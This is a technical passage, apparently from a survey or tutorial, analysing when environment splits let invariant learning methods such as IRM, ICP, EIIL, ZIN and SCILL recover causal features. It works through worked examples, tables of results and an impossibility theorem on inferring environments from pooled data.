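A valid split can still be useless, as random halves of a dataset are. A useful split has to meet two conditions. With $X_{S^*}$ for the direct causes of Y and $X$ for all the features, they are

$$\text{valid: } \; Y \perp U \mid X_{S^*}, \qquad\qquad \text{informative: } \; Y \not\perp U \mid X,$$

where $\perp$ means "independent of". The validity condition is the one that follows from the selection identity. The other condition requires U to carry information about the label even for someone who knows all the features. The best predictor based on all the features then differs between environments. If it didn't, it would satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM would choose it because no other predictor has a lower error. But this is the predictor that ERM learns anyway. (IRM compares only averages, so for IRM the mean of Y has to differ.)

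With several spurious features, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both effects of the label Y, and U changes the noise in $X_2$ while the relationship between $X_3$ and Y stays the same everywhere. The predictor that uses all the features changes, so the split is informative. But a predictor based on $X_1$ and $X_3$ doesn't change, so IRM keeps $X_3$. To remove every spurious feature, a split must change every predictor that is more accurate than the stable one.

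*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a method that learns its own split from extra information such as dates or locations. Condition 1 is that no split based on this information helps predict the label once the direct causes are known. Condition 2 is that, for each spurious feature, at least one such split changes how well that feature alone predicts the label. Under some further assumptions, the method finds exactly the direct causes if both conditions hold. If Condition 1 fails, the method misses some direct causes, and if Condition 2 fails, it keeps a spurious feature. Splitting on the label itself violates Condition 1.

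Condition 2 applies to each spurious feature separately, which can be misleading. For example, if we split the data in Example 1 by the sign of $X_1$, with all noise variances equal to 1, the mean of Y at $X_2 = 0$ is 0.326 in one half and −0.326 in the other, so $X_2$ meets Condition 2. But $X_1$ and $X_2$ together predict Y in the same way in both halves. Lin and colleagues exclude such cases by separately assuming that adding features never removes the penalty on a spurious one. They expect this assumption to hold in most cases, but it fails whenever the split depends only on the features.

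### Splitting on an input

Let U be a function of the features, $U = g(X)$, such as the dominant colour of a photograph. Anyone who knows $x$ also knows $u$, so

$$P(y \mid x, U = g(x)) = P(y \mid x).$$

For squared error, the consequence for IRM follows in three steps:

1. The best predictor on the pooled data is $f^*(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$. By the equation above, it is also the best predictor within each environment.
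2. The representation $\Phi(x) = x$ with the classifier $f^*$ therefore satisfies IRM's constraint.
3. No predictor has a lower error in any environment, so $f^*$ also minimises the sum of the errors. IRM returns $f^*$, and so does ERM, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

The same argument works if U is partly random, as long as its probabilities depend only on $x$. Arjovsky and colleagues make the related point in an appendix that if only the distribution of the features changes between environments, the representation that keeps all the features is already invariant.

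In Colored MNIST, someone who suspects that colour is spurious might pool the two training environments and split the images into red and green. Suppose red usually goes with label 1. Among images of digits 5 to 9, 94% of the red ones have label 1, but only 35% of the green ones do. The digit therefore looks like an unstable predictor, although the rule from digit to label never changed. The predictor that uses both digit and colour is optimal in both groups. Its predictions always follow colour, which is more accurate than the digit in training, so it fails in the test environment. Splitting on colour fails both conditions here because colour is an effect of the label and also a function of the image.

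The proof requires a flexible model. Let $Y = X^2$, where X is a standard Gaussian variable, and split the data by the sign of X. A straight line fitted to each half has a slope of about 2.2 where X is positive and −2.2 where X is negative. A linear method would therefore reject X, even though X is the only cause of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same equation, with environments that differ in the variance of X, to show that the only invariant linear rule can be a useless one that always predicts zero.

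One experiment by Lin and colleagues seems to contradict the proof. They predicted house prices from 17 features, including the year of construction, which they also used to make the environments. They trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on newer ones. The test mean squared error was 0.476 for ERM, 0.446 for IRM with five ten-year environments and 0.334 for ZIN. IRM's small gain is roughly what one would expect from the proof, but ZIN's is much larger. However, the proof does not cover small samples or years outside the training range. ZIN's training error was also twice ERM's, so its penalty may have helped as ordinary regularisation does, by limiting how closely the network fitted the training data.

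### Six splits of Example 1

Example 1, where $X_1$ causes Y and Y causes $X_2$, is small enough that we can work out what each method returns. All noise variances are again 1 unless stated otherwise.

Two of the splits need an attribute that affects the features. For example, two laboratories might measure $X_2$ with different precision, so the noise $N_2$ in $X_2$ has variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. In another version, the laboratories also serve different populations, and the mean of $X_1$ is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

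The table assumes samples so large that ICP rejects every false hypothesis and accepts every true one. "IRM" refers to the exact IRM problem, restricted to linear predictors, with a classifier that has an intercept.

| Split | Valid | Informative | Sets that pass ICP's test | ICP returns | IRM returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | yes | no | all four | nothing | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ (ERM) |
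| Sign of $X_1$ | yes | no | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $X_1$ | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ (ERM) |
| Noise variance of $X_2$ | yes | yes | $\emptyset$, $\{X_1\}$ | nothing | $X_1$ |
| Noise variance of $X_2$ and mean of $X_1$ | yes | yes | $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |
| Sign of $X_2$ | no | no | $\{X_2\}$, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $X_2$ | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ (ERM) |
| Sign of Y | no | yes | none | nothing | no solution |

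IRM finds the stable predictor exactly where both conditions hold. ICP follows a different pattern.

A random split leaves every relationship the same in both halves, so every set of features passes the invariance test, including the empty set. ERM gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal weight because each differs from Y by independent noise of variance 1.

When the data are split by the sign of $X_1$, the mean of Y is 0.798 in one half and −0.798 in the other, so the empty set fails. $X_2$ alone also fails because of the difference at $X_2 = 0$ described above. $X_1$ passes because the split is valid, and the pair passes because the split is a function of an input. ICP returns $X_1$, the only variable in both accepted sets. IRM selects the pair, whose mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for $X_1$ alone.

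**Noise variance of $X_2$.** Nothing upstream of $X_2$ differs between the laboratories. Y has mean 0 and variance 2 in both, so the empty set passes and ICP returns the empty set. The coefficient of $X_2$ is 2/3 in one laboratory and 1/3 in the other when Y is regressed on $X_2$ alone, and 0.5 and 0.2 when Y is regressed on both features. Both sets that contain $X_2$ therefore fail.

For IRM, we also have to rule out other combinations of the two features. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives a test for this. A linear predictor with weights $v$ consists of a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

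$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The left-hand side is the gradient that IRMv1 penalises. For $v = (a, b)$ and noise variance $\tau^2$ in $X_2$, the condition becomes

$$a^2 + 2ab + (2 + \tau^2)\,b^2 - a - 2b = 0.$$

The two laboratories give

$$a^2 + 2ab + 3b^2 - a - 2b = 0, \qquad a^2 + 2ab + 6b^2 - a - 2b = 0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $3b^2 = 0$, so $b = 0$. This leaves $a^2 = a$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. The only invariant linear predictors are therefore the zero predictor, with an error of 2, and $X_1$, with an error of 1, so IRM chooses $X_1$.

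Each equation describes an ellipse, and the two ellipses touch without crossing at the solutions. A predictor close to $X_1$ with a small weight on $X_2$ therefore almost satisfies both equations, so IRMv1 leaves some weight on $X_2$ for any finite $\lambda$. This weight is roughly 0.04 when $\lambda$ is 1,000 and 0.004 when $\lambda$ is a million.

**Noise variance of $X_2$ and mean of $X_1$.** The mean of $Y$ now differs between the laboratories, which rules out the empty set and constant predictions. The sets containing $X_2$ still fail, so either method can return only $X_1$.

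Splitting on the sign of $X_2$ breaks the relationship between $X_1$ and Y, so $X_1$ alone fails the invariance test, as does the empty set. $X_2$ alone passes because its sign adds no information about Y once $X_2$ is known, and the pair passes for the same reason. ICP therefore incorrectly identifies $X_2$, an effect of Y, as a cause.

More data would not correct this mistake. In a large sample, ICP practically always rejects the empty set and $X_1$ alone, and it accepts $X_2$ alone with a probability of at least 95%. When it does all of this, it returns exactly $X_2$. ICP therefore makes a false claim at least 95% of the time, although its error rate should be at most 5%.

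Peters and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for when the model is wrong. Under certain assumptions, ICP still returns only features that affect Y, directly or indirectly. One assumption is that no variable in the model affects which environment a case belongs to, but here $X_2$ determines the environment. Their proof removes the features that don't affect Y from an accepted set and shows that the remaining set still passes. That step fails here, because removing $X_2$ from the pair leaves $X_1$, which doesn't pass on its own.

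Splitting the data by the sign of Y makes Y always positive in one environment and always negative in the other. Every combination of feature values occurs in both environments, so the mean of Y given any representation is positive in one and negative in the other. No prediction, not even a constant one, can be optimal in both, so IRM's constraint has no solution. ICP rejects every set of features and returns nothing.

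This is the crudest of the six splits, but ICP produces no false result with it. Peters and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds when every set fails, although the method then cannot find any causes. In their gene-knockout study, they treated a poor fit for every set as a warning and made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set had a p-value above 0.1. That check would catch a split on the sign of Y, but not one on the sign of $X_2$, where two sets fit perfectly.

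Whether the predictor has an intercept matters for the splits by sign. In each of these splits, the two halves of the data are mirror images, so squares and products of the variables have the same averages in both. A linear predictor without an intercept therefore has the same error and the same gradient in the two halves. IRMv1 uses a single multiplier and no intercept, so with linear predictors through the origin it would not penalize ERM's solution, even for the split on the sign of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge a simpler version of the problem, which is that always predicting zero incurs no penalty even if the mean of Y varies between environments.

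### Why ICP and IRM disagree

ICP and IRM both look for relationships that hold in every environment, but they choose differently when several qualify. ICP returns only the variables common to all accepted sets, so it drops a true cause if even one accepted set omits it. This happens in the split by the noise variance of $X_2$, where the empty set is accepted and ICP drops $X_1$. IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest error, so it can include a spurious feature if a larger set containing that feature is accepted. In the split by the sign of $X_1$, the full set is accepted and IRM keeps $X_2$.

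The two methods therefore need different kinds of variation. ICP needs changes in the causes of Y, because otherwise the distribution of Y stays the same and the empty set passes the invariance test. Peters and colleagues note that intervening on descendants of Y does no more than rule out those variables as parents. IRM needs such interventions in Example 1, where changing the cause alone does not help.

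For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all the direct causes of Y if there is a separate intervention on every variable other than Y, or a suitable random disturbance of all those variables at once. They also prove that if one direct cause is directly affected by all the others and affects none of them, a single intervention on it is enough for ICP to find them all, for almost every choice of the model's coefficients. In Example 1, that cause is $X_1$.

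Combining two incomplete splits can make up for what each lacks. Suppose the laboratories differ only in how precisely they measure $X_2$, and we split by both laboratory and the sign of $X_1$. Of the four feature sets, only $X_1$ passes in all four environments, so both methods return it. Peters and colleagues show that adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP can identify, as long as the stable relationship also holds in the new environments. Merging environments can only shrink this set, but it leaves more data in each environment, which makes the tests more powerful.

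Adding an invalid split can undo the benefit of a valid one. If we split by both laboratory and the sign of $X_2$, no set of predictors passes the invariance test, because splitting by sign makes the relationship with $X_1$ differ between groups, and splitting by laboratory rules out every set that includes $X_2$.

### What the answers cost when $X_2$ changes

None of these mistakes increases the error on data like the training data. The next table gives each rule's mean squared error in the original model, where every noise variance is 1, and after two changes to $X_2$. In the first, $X_2$ becomes unrelated to the other variables but keeps its variance of 3. In the second, its relationship with $Y$ reverses, so that $X_2 = -Y + N_2$.

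| Rule | Who arrives at it | Original model | $X_2$ unrelated | $X_2$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | IRM: random halves, sign of $X_1$, sign of $X_2$ | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| $\frac{2}{3}X_2$ | regression on ICP's answer: sign of $X_2$ | 0.67 | 3.33 | 6 |
| $X_1$ | IRM: both splits by laboratory; ICP: sign of $X_1$, noise and mean together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always predict 0 | ICP when it returns nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |

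The stable rule has twice the error of ERM's solution while $X_2$ behaves as before. It has the lower expected error only if the chance that $X_2$ becomes unrelated is more than one third, or the chance that it reverses is more than one sixth. Someone who is confident that $X_2$ won't change should use $X_2$. For them, an uninformative split does no harm, since IRM then returns ERM's solution.

Regression on ICP's answer for the split by the sign of $X_2$ is worse than ERM in every column, because it drops the only cause and relies only on the effect. An empty answer from ICP is less harmful, because it means the data don't identify any cause, and nobody has to use it for prediction. Always predicting 0 would be as inaccurate as ERM's solution after $X_2$ becomes unrelated.

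### Selecting and intervening

The theory in the IRM paper covers environments produced by valid interventions, which leave the mean of Y given its direct causes unchanged. Both splits by laboratory qualify, since the laboratories differ only in the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$. Splitting by the sign of $X_1$ also qualifies, because $X_1$ has no causes in this model. Keeping only the cases where $X_1$ is positive therefore gives the same distribution as replacing its equation with one that produces only positive values.

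Selecting on $X_2$ has a different effect from intervening on it. Suppose an intervention replaces the equation for $X_2$ with $X_2 \leftarrow |Y + N_2|$. All values of $X_2$ are now positive, but Y is generated before $X_2$ and is unaffected, so the mean of Y given $X_1$ is still $X_1$. Keeping only the cases in which $X_2$ was already positive also yields positive values, but it changes the mean of Y given $X_1$. A selected dataset can therefore look as if someone had intervened on $X_2$, even though it violates the condition that the guarantee requires.

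Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all environments produced by valid interventions if and only if it uses only the direct causes. Two training environments cover very few of these interventions. Splitting the data into random halves and splitting it by the sign of $X_1$ are both valid, but ERM's solution is invariant across the two environments that either split produces. It would fail in a third environment with a different equation for $X_2$.

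### How much diversity is enough

The IRM paper's requirement for diversity, called linear general position, is meant to rule out such cases. Take any linear predictor that differs from the stable one by weights $x$. In environment $e$, the gradient of its squared error is twice

$$q_e = E[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - E[X^e \varepsilon^e],$$

where $\varepsilon^e$ is the noise in Y. For $d$ features and a representation of rank $r$, the requirement is that the vectors $q_e$ from the training environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions, for every non-zero $x$. If the environments pull every wrong predictor in enough different directions, no wrong predictor can satisfy all the constraints.

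Splits on an input can never meet this requirement if the best predictor is linear and differs from the stable one. ERM's solution then minimises the error in every environment, so its gradient is zero in all of them. The vectors $q_e$ for that predictor therefore span zero dimensions, no matter how many environments the split creates.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, with enough environments, the feature covariances that fail the requirement have measure zero. Informally, covariances drawn at random would practically never fail. This gives little assurance when someone makes environments by a rule, because a rule can produce the exceptional cases, as splitting on an input does.

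A split can be useful even if it fails the theorem's requirement. With two features and a representation of rank one, the theorem requires more than three environments, but the split by the noise variance of $X_2$ has only two. More laboratories of the same kind wouldn't help, because the gradient for the trivial predictor is the same in all of them. IRM still succeeds with two environments because it discards the trivial predictor for having a higher error than $X_1$.

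Diversity also can't make up for an invalid split. Splitting by the sign of $X_2$ or the sign of Y violates the theorem's other assumption, that the relationship is stable. When Lin and colleagues extend their result to linear mixtures of features, they assume validity (Condition 1) for every split the method could make and diversity (linear general position) for at least one. Their experiments use two environments by default, which would be enough for the theorem only if the representation had full rank.

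## Splits inferred by an algorithm

All the splits so far use a recorded attribute, such as a date, a laboratory or a feature. Many datasets have no suitable attribute. Treating such a dataset as one environment reduces IRM to ERM, because IRM's constraint then requires only the lowest training error (*Feature Matching Intervention*, 2025). Environment inference instead uses an algorithm to infer a split from the features and labels.

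### How EIIL divides the data

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, EIIL. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, normally by ERM.
2. Freeze this model and sort the examples into two environments so that its predictions violate invariance as much as possible.
3. Train a new model on the two environments with an invariant learner such as IRM.

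The reasoning is that the reference model has probably learned a spurious correlation. Environments that differ greatly in how its predictions relate to the labels should reveal that correlation to the new model.

The sorting step uses the IRMv1 penalty in reverse. EIIL takes the predictor $\Phi$ as fixed, instead of the environments, and gives each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The error in that environment is

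$$\tilde{R}^e(\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. EIIL chooses the probabilities that make the gradient with respect to the dummy multiplier as large as possible.

With two labels and the usual logistic loss, we can solve this by hand. The gradient is a sum with one term per example. The term is negative if the reference model classifies the example correctly, since a more confident output would lower the loss, and positive if the model is wrong. Terms of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so the gradients are largest when one environment contains everything the model got right and the other contains all its errors. EIIL therefore splits the data by whether the reference model was correct.

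As a shortcut for large datasets, Creager and colleagues group the examples into bins by the reference model's output and put the two labels in different environments within each bin. On 269,038 online comments, this again separated the errors from the rest. They note that other solutions score equally well, including a useless one that puts label 1 in the same environment in every bin. The environments then match the two labels, which is like sorting the cow and camel pictures by animal.

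### Why a split that uses the label can work

EIIL's split is valid in Colored MNIST, even though it looks like the kind that Peters and colleagues rule out. The split depends on whether a model was correct, which can't be determined without the label.

When the two training environments are pooled, colour agrees with the label in 85% of images. Of the digits 5 to 9 (digit class 1), 75% have label 1. A reference model that used only colour would be wrong exactly where colour and label disagree, so EIIL would split the images by whether colour and label agree. Creager and colleagues prove that no other split violates invariance more for such a model.

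Among images of digit class 1, colour agrees with the label in 85% of those with label 1 and in 85% of those with label 0. By the selection identity, the share with label 1 where they agree is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.85}{0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.85} = 0.75.$$

The split is valid and informative. Where colour and label disagree, the calculation uses 0.15 instead of 0.85 and gives the same answer. Colour predicts the label perfectly in one part and is always wrong in the other.

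This works because, in this dataset, a random draw independent of everything else decides whether an image gets the opposite colour. Agreement records the outcome of that draw. We need the label to compute agreement, but the label does not affect it, so agreement is not a descendant of the label.

The symmetry is easily broken. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images with label 1 but only 70% of those with label 0. Agreement now carries information about the label, so the split is no longer valid. The table compares these two cases with a split on colour alone, which we have already seen fail.

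| Split | Part | Share of images | Share with label 1 | $P(Y=1 \mid \text{digit class } 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 85% for both labels | agree | 85% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| | disagree | 15% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Agreement, 90% and 70% | agree | 80% | 0.563 | 0.794 |
| | disagree | 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Colour alone, 85% agreement | colour of label 1 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.944 |
| | colour of label 0 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.346 |

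In the asymmetric case, no function of digit class and colour satisfies IRM's constraint, not even a constant, because the share of examples with label 1 differs between the parts. IRMv1 only penalises violations, so it would still return a predictor, but which one would depend on $\lambda$.

### When the reference model learns the wrong thing

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on Colored MNIST and on two datasets where ERM does badly on particular groups, Waterbirds and CivilComments. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Its hardest group, water birds on land, has only 56 training images. In CivilComments, the collection of online comments mentioned above, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

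| Dataset | Measure | ERM | EIIL | Given environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On Colored MNIST, the inferred split did slightly better than the dataset's original environments. This is plausible because the link between colour and label differs by only ten percentage points between the original environments but reverses between the inferred ones.

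The other two results are weaker evidence about invariance, because the last step for these datasets used group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst environment and doesn't look for a stable relationship. The results still show that the split can find neglected examples. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues also tuned every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing the groups there.

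On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a partly trained reference model than with a fully trained one. "Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" suggests that this may be because networks learn easy features, such as the background, early in training. A simpler problem is that the ERM reference model eventually classified every training image correctly, which left EIIL no errors to use for splitting the data.

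One experiment varies the label noise in Colored MNIST, which is normally 25%. EIIL did at least as well as IRM when the noise was above 20%. Between 10% and 20% it was worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed. With little noise, the digit predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model learns the digit and misclassifies the images with flipped labels. Splitting the data by these errors produces one part where the digit always matches the label and another where it never does, while colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both. An invariant learner given these parts as environments rejects the digit and keeps colour, as it is designed to.

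Creager and colleagues confirmed this explanation by using a hand-coded colour predictor as the reference model. EIIL then did well at every noise level.

### The same data with two causal explanations

Could a better algorithm notice that it had picked the wrong feature? Lin and colleagues prove that it could not, if features and labels are all it has. Their counterexample has two binary features and a binary label. In the pooled data, $X_1$ agrees with the label in 75% of cases and $X_2$ in 85%, independently of each other. Two different processes produce exactly this distribution:

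- $X_1$ determines the label with 25% noise, and the label determines $X_2$, which agrees with it in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. This is Colored MNIST, with $X_1$ as the digit and $X_2$ as colour.
- $X_2$ determines the label with 15% noise, and the label determines $X_1$, which agrees with it in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other.

Their Theorem 1 extends this to pooled data in general. If one assignment of features as stable or spurious generates a distribution, another assignment generates the same distribution but makes some of the spurious features stable. More data would therefore not help to tell the two assignments apart.

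Lin and colleagues built an image dataset called MCOLOR from the second process. In MCOLOR, colour is the stable feature and the digit is spurious. At test time, the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of cases in each dataset.

| Method | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

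EIIL learned to recognize the digit both times. Its training accuracy was also nearly the same, at 72.5% and 74.0%, so a user could not have told from training that one of the two models would fail.

Splitting the data by whether colour agrees with the label is valid in Colored MNIST, where agreement reflects the noise in colour. It is not valid in MCOLOR, where agreement reflects the noise in the label, and colour always predicts the label correctly in one part and incorrectly in the other. The pooled data are the same in both cases, and the split produces the same groups of examples. Validity therefore depends on the causal process as well as the data, and no statistic computed from the pooled features and labels can establish it.

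EIIL gets around the theorem by assuming that whatever the reference model learns is spurious. This assumption is reasonable in benchmarks designed to mislead ERM, but much riskier on an ordinary dataset, where the best predictor may well be a cause.

### Adding information from outside

In Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, a function $\rho$ turns extra information Z, such as dates, into probabilities of belonging to $K$ environments. ZIN learns this function together with the predictor:

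$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\Phi) - R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big].$$

$R$ is the error on all the data, and $R_k$ is the part of that error from environment $k$. The classifier $w$ is used in every environment, and $w_k$ only in environment $k$. Each bracket is therefore how much a classifier made for that environment can reduce the error there. ZIN searches for the split that makes the total reduction as large as possible, and for features that keep it small even under that split.

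The formula also shows why $\rho$ must not use the label. If it did, the maximisation would put each label in its own environment, where a classifier that always predicts that label makes no errors. The brackets would then add up to $R(w,\Phi)$ for any features, so the objective would be $(1+\lambda)R(w,\Phi)$ and ZIN would return the same model as ERM.

Lin and colleagues prove that their validity condition also fails when a split can depend on features and label together. They apply this result to EIIL because it assigns each example its own weight. The result is compatible with EIIL's success on Colored MNIST, because the condition covers every split a method could make, while EIIL's reference model leads it to one particular split, which may be valid.

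They recommend using as much information as possible for Z, provided that the direct causes of Y block every path between Z and Y. Z must not be a direct cause or an effect of Y. Choosing Z therefore requires knowing part of the causal graph, though less than is needed to name the spurious features.

One of their simulations shows the benefit of using time as Z. The stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The spurious feature agrees 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second, or about 85% overall. The stable feature is therefore the better predictor in the pooled data, and EIIL does badly in this case. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 16.8%, compared with 57.3% for ERM. When the stable feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time, EIIL did better than ERM, with 49.2% against 25.8%. ZIN, with time as Z, reached 85.4% in the first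 case and 75.4% in the second, almost the same as IRM with the true environments.

Results on real data were less clear-cut. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling, with gender as the spurious feature and other annotations of the photographs as Z. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. However, one of the seven was high cheekbones, and smiling plausibly affects whether an annotator marks that attribute. In a land-cover task that tested models on Africa after training them elsewhere, location worked better as Z than climate did (66.1% against 62.5%). Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that climate carries about the label. EIIL reached 64.8% on this task without any Z, so its assumption is sometimes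 useful outside artificial benchmarks too.

### Balancing the labels in each group

In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) study the conditions that inferred groups must meet for an invariant learner to succeed. They assume that the stable and spurious features are independent given the label, as digit and colour are in Colored MNIST, and that the groups depend only on the spurious features and the label.

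Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for what grouping does. For stable features $v$ and group $g$,

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid v, g)}{P(Y=0 \mid v, g)} = \frac{P(v \mid Y=1)}{P(v \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P(Y=1 \mid g)}{P(Y=0 \mid g)}.$$

Only the last factor depends on the group, so the stable relationship is the same in every group exactly when the ratio of the labels is the same. Chen and colleagues call this condition the label balance criterion. In the table of Colored MNIST splits, the digit's relationship with the label is intact only in splits where both parts have the same share of label 1.

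The criterion is easy to check, and real data can fail it badly. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs on which models learn to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, often by counting shared words. On MNLI, EIIL's sorting step produced one group with 2.87 examples of label 0 for each example of label 1, and another with 0.17. If the assumptions hold, the odds of label 0 given the same stable evidence are 17 times as high in the first group as in the second. When that evidence favours neither label, the chance of label 0 would be 74% in the first group and 15% in the second.

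To correct this, Chen and colleagues multiply the loss on each example by $P(Y=y)/P(Y=y \mid g)$, which gives every group the label ratio of the whole dataset. In the asymmetric version of Colored MNIST, the weighting restores the 0.794 and 0.5 to 0.75. It does the same for the split on colour alone. But it relies on the independence assumption, which they name as their main limitation.

Even when the labels are balanced, the groups may not reveal every spurious feature. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and a patch in the corner of the image agrees 80% of the time, independently given the label. A reference model that uses only these two features follows colour whenever they conflict, so EIIL splits the data by whether colour agrees with the label. The patch agrees with the label 80% of the time in both groups, so the invariant learner keeps it, just as it keeps the digit.

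Chen and colleagues call the missing requirement falsity exposure. Whenever a function of the spurious features predicts the label, its relationship with the label must differ between groups. For a linear model, Zhou and colleagues similarly require that some difference between environments expose every spurious direction.

To meet both requirements, Chen and colleagues propose SCILL, which sorts the examples by the reference model's output and repeatedly splits them at the median until a statistical test finds little association between that output and the label within each group. It then applies the weights. If the reference model were perfect, using all the spurious features and nothing else, those features would no longer predict the label anywhere in the weighted data, and even ERM would ignore them. The invariance penalty therefore matters only because real reference models are imperfect.

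SCILL was tested on digits with a spurious colour and a spurious patch. With IRM as the learner and settings chosen on data from the test distribution, SCILL scored 67.5%, compared with 63.6% for EIIL and 54.5% for ERM. The best possible score was 75%. With settings chosen on data like the training data, SCILL scored 62.5%, while EIIL and ERM both scored 50.6%. SCILL without weights was no better than ERM.

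The results on language support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues trained the models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where counting shared words doesn't predict the label. ERM scored 64.9%, EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. Adding the weights to EIIL's groups gave 63.9%, and removing them from SCILL gave 64.3%, so neither the weights nor the finer groups were enough alone.

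### Splitting text with corrupted inputs

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, try to make sure that the reference model learns only spurious features. They want classifiers that can filter toxic text from the output of a language model, even when users' prompts lead to text unlike the training data. Their method, EVIAN, works as follows:

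1. Corrupt each text in a way that destroys the real relationship with toxicity but keeps the spurious ones.
2. Train a model to predict toxicity from the corrupted texts.
3. Group the original texts by this model's predictions, for example into a high half and a low half, and train an invariant learner on the groups.

One corruption shuffles the words of a comment. Another keeps only the comment's metadata, such as who wrote it. Each requires a judgement about what makes a comment toxic. Shuffling seems doubtful here, because an insult is usually still recognisable when its words are out of order.

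Unlike EIIL, EVIAN doesn't use an example's own label to place it in a group, except through the label's influence on training. This avoids the danger of selecting on the label. But when EVIAN uses shuffled words, the group depends only on the text and some random shuffling, so the split is on an input. As we saw, exact IRM gives the same result as ERM on such a split if the model is flexible enough. A split based on metadata can be informative because metadata is not part of the text.

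Zheng and colleagues trained on CivilComments and tested on text that the language model GPT-3 wrote in response to two sets of prompts. They used three invariant learners. One of these, V-REx, penalises differences in average error between environments, so it can differ from ERM even when the data are split on an input. When they chose the penalty strength without data from the test distribution, no combination of split and learner was significantly better than ERM.

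With such data, one EVIAN combination, V-REx with the metadata split, helped on one set of prompts. It lowered the loss from 1.02 to 0.69, while shuffling raised it to 1.11. But most of the improvement was in how well the predicted probabilities matched reality. On F1, a score that combines missed toxic texts and false alarms, the metadata split got 0.18 (standard deviation 0.11), ERM got 0.14, and a plain split by the number of identity mentions got 0.22.

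### Later methods and their assumptions

Newer methods can't escape the impossibility theorem either, so each needs an assumption from somewhere. Many still bet on the mistakes of a first model. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, write the bet down as a formal assumption: the first model's prediction matches the spurious attribute in all but a small fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. Their method sends correctly classified examples to one branch of a tree and errors to another, then repeats the process. If the attribute agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of cases, the share of errors in which the two conflict is

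$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For Waterbirds, they take $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$. Birds on the unusual background make up 72% of the errors, compared with 5% of all images. The other 28% are birds on their usual background that the model got wrong, so even when the assumption holds, a split by errors only approximates a split by agreement. In MCOLOR the assumption is false, because a first model that follows colour is following the cause.

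Garg and colleagues also describe XRM, which trains two networks on separate halves of the data and builds environments from the confident mistakes each makes on the half it hasn't seen. This addresses the problem of a reference model memorising its training data, but it doesn't show whether the patterns both networks rely on are spurious.

In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) rely less on the inferred split because they use it to choose between models, not to impose an invariance constraint. They apply EIIL to validation data, divide each environment by label, and choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Within a class, the share of minority examples differed between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average. A poor split can still lead to a poor choice of model. They also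 still assume that high loss identifies minority examples, both when they apply EIIL and when they select examples for retraining.

Another approach is to cluster the examples. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) learns separate stable and environmental features and uses K-means clustering to infer the environments. This assumes that the model can already tell the two kinds of features apart. The training objective encourages labels and environments to be independent given the stable features, which is the validity condition. However, it applies this condition to the learned features and takes the clusters as given, so if the clusters are wrong, training will adapt the features to them.

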